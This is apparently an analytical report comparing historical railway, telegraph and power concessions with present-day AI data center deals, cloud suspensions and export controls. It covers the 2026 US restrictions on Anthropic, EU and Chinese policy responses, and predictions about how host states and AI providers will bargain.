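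A provider's promise to sue a government also does little for the customer when the provider itself decides that sanctions require a suspension. Nayara had to sue Microsoft, and it regained its services faster than most lawsuits against a government would have allowed. For a customer in a country with strong courts, the right to sue the provider's local subsidiary may be more useful than that promise.

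### Local hosting

After the June order, Austria urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Whether that would help depends on who holds the weights and runs the service. If Anthropic ran its own models in Europe, an American order could still force it to shut them down.

A European operator with its own copy of the weights could keep a model running without Anthropic's help. But the American letter also required a licence for transfers within a foreign country, so an operator that obeyed it might still have to stop. The arrangement would also require Anthropic to hand over its most valuable property, and Europe would still need the company's cooperation to get the next version.

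When a local company runs a cloud on American software, it controls the accounts, so the American supplier can't lock out a customer directly. But the supplier can still stop providing updates. Microsoft has promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if a court forces it to stop. This would give the partners more time, but they would need engineers who could find and fix flaws in a very large, unfamiliar codebase.

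### Changing suppliers

The ICC is reportedly replacing Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* explains that Washington was thought to be considering sanctions on the whole court, which could have affected its use of American technology. Nobody can withdraw open-source software once a customer has installed it. If the court also runs its own servers, no outside company can close its accounts, so the switch reduces its dependence more than a promise or a local data center would. The court will still need equipment to run the software and people to maintain it.

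After switching to an Indian email company, Nayara depended on a supplier under Indian law. That is an improvement for an Indian refiner, because its own government and courts have the most power over the supplier. But Nayara had lost other services besides email, and it was still asking the court to make Microsoft restore them. Replacing a single tool in an emergency is much easier than replacing the system that holds a company's data.

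### Europe's proposed cloud law

Reiners (2026) observes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the brief loss of the American models strengthened Europe's wish for its own AI. The European Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, nine days before the order. The act was still a proposal in mid-November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service described its two aims as increasing Europe's computing capacity and reducing its dependence on foreign providers.

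The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claims that no American provider could legally meet the standards, because the CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect much less change. They argue that the proposal treats dependence as an information security problem, and that its legal test of preserving "public order" would exclude public sector activities from part of the system.

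Both assessments could be right, since a strict standard changes little if few buyers have to use it. The CLOUD Act concerns access to data, not suspension of service. A European company could keep its customers' files from American authorities and still depend on American chips and software to stay in business.

Members of the European Parliament want the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). Critics, mostly outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory. In June, the Commission had itself warned that US controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory," according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

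### Bans based on ownership

Providers also refuse customers on their own initiative. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, so a Singapore company that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese company cannot use Anthropic's models, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

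An ownership test is easier to apply than the June order's nationality test, because a provider can ask a business who owns it. Under an ownership ban, a local company in the host state could lose its AI service because it accepted a new foreign investor. Rosneft's stake in Nayara alone would have been just under a 50 percent limit, but the European Union sanctioned Nayara by name.

### China's draft controls on models abroad

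On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign ministry could therefore use a restricted Chinese model over the internet without a Chinese export licence, but a Chinese company would need one to install the model in the ministry's own data center.

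Rong (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world") that the draft would restrict a model if its training took at least 10^26 calculations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. The draft would separately restrict models trained on data that China classes as important, and ban those trained on its "core data." Technology that is already public would be exempt, which matters greatly for the best-known Chinese models.

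| Model | Why it would qualify | Are the weights public? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | In its open version | Open version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top-ten ranking, with 1.6 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |

The draft would steer foreign users of closed Chinese models toward online access, which the provider can end at any time, rather than local copies, which are hard to take back. The draft would also simplify licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centers abroad. A host state could then have such a center on its territory while the Chinese company kept possession of the model.

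Online access is not guaranteed either. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

China has shown that moving a company abroad does not free its technology from Chinese control. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Rong, Chinese regulators in April 2026 ordered Meta and Manus to undo the deal, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

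Open weights protect host states best against both the US and Chinese governments, but those states still depend on Chinese companies for the next version and on the Chinese government for permission to release it. In October, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public consultation on the draft rules closed on November 15. Until the final rules appear, Chinese exporters must register certain transfers in advance.

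## Which patterns carry over to data centers and models

A cloud provider can switch off its service from another continent, which no railway company could do to a railway. Other parts of an AI deal, such as the land, the power supply and the building, are much more like the infrastructure that states fought over in the past. This table compares the six historical cases with the three current ones.

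| Case | Contract length | Who bore the losses | What triggered the dispute | Who gained | Who depended on whom afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian railways | 99 years, with purchase dates at 25 and 50 | Indian treasury | Cost of the guarantee | Shareholders, especially after 1869 | State needed the companies less and less |
| Delagoa Bay railway | 99 years, cancelled in the sixth | Investors at first, then Portugal | Fares and a missed deadline | Portugal, after a costly award | Portugal needed traffic from the interior |
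| Argentine railways | Tax terms for 40 years, to 1947 | Treasury at first, shareholders after 1929 | Exchange rates and frozen charges | Farmers and the treasury in the 1930s | Little dependence on either side |
| Chinese cables and radio | Exclusive rights to the end of 1930 | Customers in China, through high prices | Competing land lines, then radio | Cable companies until 1930, then China | Companies needed China's permission |
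| ITT telephones | 20 years in Spain, permits in Argentina | ITT in part, with US insurance in Chile | Foreign control and the purchase price | ITT, through supply contracts | Spain and Argentina needed ITT's equipment |
| Dabhol power station | 20 years | Investors, lenders and the state utility | Price and unused capacity | No clear winner | Only the contract tied the state to the company |
| Stargate UAE | Tenancy not public; G42's licence exemption ends in April 2027 | Probably G42, if chips stop arriving | Chip exports and ownership | UAE in chip numbers, US in control | UAE needs American chips and models |
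| Data centers in Kenya and India | None agreed in Kenya; Indian tax holiday to 2047 | Companies, unless a state guarantees demand | Kenya's refusal to guarantee demand | Kenya avoided a liability but has no center | Not yet settled |
| Cloud suspensions | Ordinary service contracts | Customers | Sanctions and export controls | US government, which won promises from Anthropic | Customers need the provider and its home state |

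The written length of a contract was a poor guide to how long it lasted. India and Portugal both granted 99-year concessions, but India bought out its first company after 30 years and Portugal cancelled its concession in the sixth year. Whether a country still depended on the original company after a takeover had more to do with technology than with ownership. India could soon run trains without the original companies, whereas Spain owned its telephone network and still bought most of its equipment from ITT for decades.

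### Which states took over their railways

Nine cases are too few to show what kind of state takes over private infrastructure. *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems* (Bogart, 2008) compared railways in 35 countries and colonies between 1860 and 1912. By 1910, states had taken over more than 50,000 miles of track, about a tenth of the total.

Bogart used official statistics that listed how many miles of railway companies and the state owned each year, but not how many changed hands. He therefore counted any fall in private mileage as a takeover. In Russia, companies owned 9,480 miles in 1894 and 8,421 in 1895, so he counted 1,059 miles as taken over. State mileage rose by 2,309 in the same year, so the government probably also opened about 1,250 miles of new line.

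This method overstates takeovers when companies close lines and understates them when companies open new ones. If a state bought 100 miles in a year when companies opened 60 elsewhere, Bogart would record a takeover of only 40 miles. He checked several large drops against British government reports and found documented purchases that explained them. His figures do not separate fair purchases from seizures, or foreign companies from domestic ones. He also lists Portugal among the countries with few or no takeovers, presumably because the Delagoa Bay line was in Mozambique.

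Takeovers were more common where the executive faced few checks, where the law followed French or German codes, and where neighboring countries were militarily strong. In a comparison of 29 countries in 1910, each extra point on a seven-point index of checks on the executive lowered the chance of significant takeovers by 27 percentage points. French or German civil law raised it by 65 percentage points.

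These large effects are imprecise because they come from so few countries, but Bogart found the same pattern when he followed countries over time. When a country gained a point on the index, the share of track its government had taken over was about 2 percentage points lower five years later.

Checks on the executive mattered because ministers had to win votes. Japan's parliament rejected a takeover in 1891 and approved one in 1906 only after members shouted at and wrestled each other. Swiss voters rejected one plan before approving a larger one in 1898.

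However, Swiss democracy did not protect the companies from a low offer. Their concessions required independent arbitrators to settle disputes over a purchase. In 1896, a year before the takeover law, Switzerland moved those disputes to its federal courts. The government then offered an average of 406 francs a share for the five largest companies, 9 percent below the market price of 445.

Railway building slowed after takeovers. In the year of a takeover and the next four, annual network growth averaged 0.92 percentage points lower than in the four years before. But growth had already begun to fall the year before the largest takeovers, so a slowdown may have prompted some of those takeovers.

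To separate cause from effect, Bogart used legal systems and political institutions to predict takeovers. He assumed that these had no other lasting effect on railway building after allowing for income, borrowing costs and similar factors. He estimated that taking over another 13 percent of the network cut its annual growth by about 1.3 percentage points. The result is only weakly significant, and a simpler regression found almost no effect. The evidence about which states took over railways is therefore stronger than the evidence that takeovers slowed railway growth.

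The UAE looks like a risky host by Bogart's measures, because it has few checks on its executive and a hostile neighbor across the Gulf. But the lack of checks also attracts data centers, because officials can order state utilities to give them priority. A foreign investor may therefore have to choose between a quick start and secure ownership. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that before the war with Iran, an AI data center in the UAE took about 22 months from approval to running chips, the shortest time in the ten countries studied.

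### Does the bargain still turn against the investor?

The obsolescing bargain fits only some of the historical cases. It describes Delagoa Bay and Argentina in the 1930s fairly well. However, investors in Indian railways won better terms after building the track, and at Dabhol the state turned against the deal before the company had finished the first phase.

Bogart's data partly support the theory. As countries grew richer, they took over more of their railways where the network was already dense, but less where it was sparse. In a rich country with a dense network, the state could gain more profit from capital that investors had already sunk.

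Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that relative bargaining power explained how companies and governments dealt with each other. Unlike in mining and oil, however, power did not steadily shift to the host government. It could shift where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to the company's operations elsewhere. Where technology kept changing, power shifted to the host very slowly, and the company's power could grow.

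An AI data center combines both kinds of asset. The land, the power connection and the building cannot be moved, so the host's position improves once they are in place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government can more easily regulate and inspect a company that has sunk money in the country than one that serves it from abroad. But the chips and models inside keep changing, and a local copy of a model falls behind without the provider's updates, so the host can lose power over the service even as it gains power over the building.

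Takeovers may also have become rarer because governments became more welcoming to foreign investment. Wint and Grosse (2009), in *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?*, describe a fundamental shift in this direction in developing countries over several decades. If that is the reason, the recent decline in takeovers is weak evidence about whether governments or investors would prevail if governments turned hostile again.

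### Seizing a data center and seizing a railway

In an example with invented figures, a state seizes a data center on the day it opens. The center cost $4 billion, including $3 billion for chips that last five years, and brings in $1.5 billion after running costs in its first year. That income would have fallen by 20 percent a year under its owner as newer centers opened, but it falls by 40 percent a year under the state, which gets no new chips and no updates to its models or software. Another state seizes a railway that also cost $4 billion and earns a steady $400 million a year for 40 years.

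| Total income since the seizure, $ billion | Data center | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| After 2 years | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| After 5 years | 3.46 | 2.00 |
| After 10 years | 3.46 | 4.00 |
| After 40 years | 3.46 | 16.00 |

After two years, the data center has brought in three times as much as the railway. But its income stops when the chips fail, and the railway's total income overtakes it in the ninth year. The state still has the building and the power connection, but it can use them only if somebody sells it new chips.

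The state could instead have left the company alone and taken a quarter of its income in tax. The data center's owner would have paid about $250 million a year on average and kept replacing the chips. From the fourteenth year, a state that seized the center would be worse off than one that taxed it. The railway would have paid $100 million a year in tax, so a state that seized it stays $300 million a year ahead for as long as the trains run.

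Compensation makes the difference larger. If each state had to repay the $4 billion construction cost, the data center would bring in over $500 million less than the state paid, while the railway would bring in $12 billion more.

These results do not depend much on the chips lasting five years. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. With a three-year life, the seized center would bring in $2.94 billion, only 15 percent less. It matters more whether the provider can delete its model weights remotely. If it can, the state would have to rent out the bare hardware or run open-weight models on it. If that halved the income, seizure would be worse than taxation from the seventh year.

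Data center investors face the risk of seizure for a shorter time than railway investors did, but the risk returns each time the owner installs new chips. A seizure brings in $3.46 billion if the state acts immediately, about $1.9 billion if it waits two years, and only about $0.6 billion after four. A government that desperately needs money this year and does not expect to be in office in fourteen years could still find a seizure worthwhile.

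### How a guarantee can restrain a government

A guarantee can give such a government a more immediate reason not to expropriate. *Financing Infrastructure in the Shadow of Expropriation* (Acharya, Parlatore and Sundaresan, 2024) models a project in which investors put up the money, an operator builds and runs the project, and the government decides how much of the income the operator may keep. An operator who expects to keep too little stops making an effort, which makes the project more likely to fail. Expropriation in this model includes forced price cuts as well as outright seizure.

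In an invented example, a project costs 100. It pays 190 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80 percent of the time if the operator works hard and 50 percent if not. The operator works hard only if a success earns it at least 30. Investors want an average of 104 back.

Without a guarantee, investors need 130 from a success, because an 80 percent chance of 130 is worth 104 on average. That leaves the government 30 from a success, or 24 on average. If the government also takes the operator's 30, it gets 60 from a success, but the chance of success falls to 50 percent, so it averages 30. The government therefore gains by taking the operator's share, and investors who foresee this will not lend.

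Now suppose the government promises investors 40 if the project fails, so they need only 120 from a success. If the government leaves the operator alone, it gets 40 four times out of five and pays 40 the fifth time, which still averages 24. If it takes the operator's 30, it gets 70 half the time and pays 40 the other half, which averages 15. The guarantee costs the government nothing on average if it leaves the operator alone, but taking the operator's share now leaves it 9 worse off.

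In general, the government leaves the operator alone if

K + G ≥ p(A + C) / (q − p)

K is the guarantee, and G is the government's income from a success. A is the share the operator needs, and C is anything else the government gains by taking that share, such as votes. The chance of success is q with effort and p without it. In the example, C is zero and the right-hand side is 50. The left-hand side is 30 without the guarantee and 80 with it.

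The guarantee has to go to investors who are separate from the operator, because an operator with a guarantee has less reason to work hard. India's 5 percent guarantee went to shareholders of the companies that built and ran the railways, which helps explain Laing's complaint about careless spending. The companies would have had more to lose if the guarantee had gone to separate lenders.

The restraint also works only if the government pays. In the basic model, the government cannot break its promise to investors or promise more money than it has. Acharya and colleagues suggest that guarantees may be most useful in emerging economies but more common in developed ones, which can better afford them.

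A guarantee to the lenders would make the state pay when its interference caused the project to fail. The capacity commitment that Microsoft and G42 wanted from Kenya would not have provided the same protection. Such commitments usually cover only available capacity, so a state that shut the center down through its own interference might owe nothing unless the contract provided for compensation.

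### Seven predictions

The following predictions concern large deals between host states and foreign AI providers. Some predictions will be hard to check because many of the contracts are secret.

#### Early renegotiation

Parties to most large AI infrastructure deals will change important terms within about three years of signing. In Latin America, the first renegotiation came after about two years in the early contracts and one year in later ones. Maharashtra cancelled the Dabhol contract after 20 months. The terms most likely to change cover construction and operation, such as who pays, how much capacity the company provides and by when. Contracts with generous payment commitments should change less often, as such contracts did in electricity.

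The Emirati deal already partly fits this prediction. Months after the May 2025 agreement, the UAE's promised investments in the United States were still unsettled and were delaying chip deliveries, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. The prediction will be wrong if most deals signed in 2025 and 2026 reach 2030 with their prices, capacity and deadlines unchanged.

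#### Guarantees under fiscal strain

A state that has promised to pay for computing capacity will probably stop paying or demand new terms if its finances collapse. Argentina fell behind on its railway guarantees in the 1890s, and Maharashtra stopped paying for Dabhol's electricity in 2001. Colonial India kept paying its railway guarantees, but the investors' own government controlled its treasury. In AI deals the risk falls on whoever financed the building and the chips, and it is greatest where the contract sets prices in dollars. A government that went through a debt crisis and still paid in full for idle computers would be strong evidence against this prediction.

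#### Fixed dates

Bargaining will intensify as an expiry date approaches, and the side that gains from expiry will wait for it. China recovered control of its cable traffic largely by letting the companies' exclusive rights run out. Spain pressed ITT hardest in 1944, the year the company's contract ended.

The nearest important date in AI is April 6, 2027. To keep its chip approval after that, G42 will probably have to give something up, such as majority ownership. If the US government renews the approval in full and gets nothing in return, this prediction will have failed its first clear test.

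#### Strategic rivalry

States under military threat will insist more strongly than others on owning or running the data centers that their armed forces use. Bogart found more railway takeovers in countries with strong neighbors, and India took over the Sind, Punjab and Delhi railway partly because the army needed it. Threatened states will probably focus on owning the buildings and chips, which they can do without having a provider's model weights. The UAE's armed forces can already import American chips without a licence. The prediction would be wrong if threatened states accepted foreign operators for military computing as readily as safe states do.

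#### Squeezing instead of seizing

Host governments that want more money will usually raise taxes or charges without taking over the company. Argentina reduced railway profits through exchange rates and frozen freight rates. Bogart reports that the most profitable railway company in Italy paid much higher taxes in the three years before the state took it over.

The host's best leverage is its control of land and power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that doubling electricity prices would cost a 100-megawatt American data center $441 million over its life, out of a total value of about $10 billion. The owner would object but keep operating. Cutting off the power would hurt much more, since such a center can bring in nearly $200 million a month when new. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that investors have given too little attention to the risk that a host changes the rules once they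 can no longer move the asset. The historical pattern will not have carried over if outright seizures turn out to be more common than special taxes and charges.

#### New technology and exclusivity

Exclusive rights will lose most of their value when a good substitute appears, even if the contract still has years to run. Trucks weakened Argentina's railway companies, and radio weakened the cable companies in China. The equivalent in AI is open model weights that anyone can download. The comparison with radio is wrong if open models match closed ones on the work governments need and governments still renew exclusive contracts with closed providers at the old price.

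#### Dependence after a takeover

A state that takes over a foreign data center will soon have to make a deal with a foreign supplier, quite possibly the former operator, for chips, model weights and technical support. Spain and Argentina both signed supply contracts with ITT when they bought its networks.

Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project outside the United States for which they had chip information. If a state ran a seized data center for five years without foreign chips, models or support and kept most of its customers, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

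### Open-weight models as a second supplier

Radio helped China by giving it someone else to deal with. An open-weight model can do the same for a state that relies on a closed AI service, even if the state never switches. Suppose a closed model is worth $100 million a year to a ministry, while an open model is worth $70 million and costs $20 million to run, for a net gain of $50 million. The closed provider can then charge at most $50 million before the ministry does better by switching. Without an alternative, it could charge up to $100 million. If switching costs $30 million, spread over three years, the limit rises to $60 million a year.

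How much protection an open model gives depends on the work. Kimi K3, a leading open model, fell well short of the best American models in the simulated network attack that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. That gap matters much more for cyber defense than for translating letters or summarizing files. A ministry that kept a tested open model on its own machines could have continued routine work during the suspension of June 2026.

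But open weights replace only one layer, so the ministry still needs chips and someone to release the next version. Kshirsagar sees open models as the main hope for spreading the benefits of AI beyond a few large cloud companies, but thinks they will need government help, such as public access to computing power.

A state with open weights therefore has a better fallback than China had before radio. But it is in a weaker position than China was after radio arrived, because a radio station stayed useful for years without new equipment from abroad.

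### Objections to the comparison

Delagoa Bay, Dabhol and ITT in Chile are well known because they went badly, so relying on famous disputes exaggerates how often deals collapse. Broader counts show fewer failures. States took over about a tenth of the world's railway track, and in the worldwide count that Guasch cites, fewer than 2 percent of private infrastructure projects were canceled. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers in 12 percent of 775 data center projects. The true share is probably higher, because many projects were new and companies seldom publicize their problems.

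Renegotiation looks common in broader counts of concessions. By 2006 Chile had renegotiated 47 of the 50 concessions that its public works ministry awarded between 1992 and 2005, according to *Renegotiations* (2014). Guasch's earlier data put Chile's rate at only 9 percent. The prediction of early renegotiation is therefore fairly secure, but the prediction about dependence after a takeover is much less so because it relies mainly on one company, ITT.

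Colonial power also distorts the record. London overruled the Indian government, Britain announced that it would send warships to Delagoa Bay, and China extended the cable monopoly while foreign armies were on its territory. Without these three cases, the predictions about early renegotiation, broken guarantees and dependence on suppliers would still have support from places that governed themselves. But the prediction about strategic rivalry would depend almost entirely on Bogart, whose comparison of countries in 1910 leaves out India, Egypt and Australia.

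Stronger states still put pressure on weaker ones, now often by withholding chips, but this pressure no longer reliably helps their own companies. In the past, when Britain and the United States intervened, they usually did so to protect their companies' investments. In June 2026, the US government cut off Anthropic's foreign customers against the company's wishes.

The historical cases are a poor guide to disputes in which a company and its home government disagree. In such a dispute, the host country is in conflict with the home government, though it signed its contract with the company. The nearest precedent is from 1941, when American officials objected to ITT's plan to sell its Spanish network with German financing.

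The most serious objection is that AI hardware ages too fast. Kshirsagar notes that railway track from the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, and that locomotives and wagons lasted 20 to 40 years. If a state took over a data center's chips after 20 years, they would be obsolete. Reversion and distant purchase dates, which mattered so much in India, therefore work poorly for chips and models. A host would do better to bargain for replacement chips every few years.

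The objection is much weaker for land, power and buildings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the wait for a grid connection can reach seven years in Germany and northern Virginia and ten in the Netherlands. A host with a working connection has something a provider cannot quickly find elsewhere, and it keeps that advantage through several generations of chips.

American researchers have begun to worry about this form of dependence. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over American decisions if much of the country's AI infrastructure moved abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare such hosts to OPEC's oil exporters. They think hosts that could credibly threaten to take even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power offline could probably do real harm.
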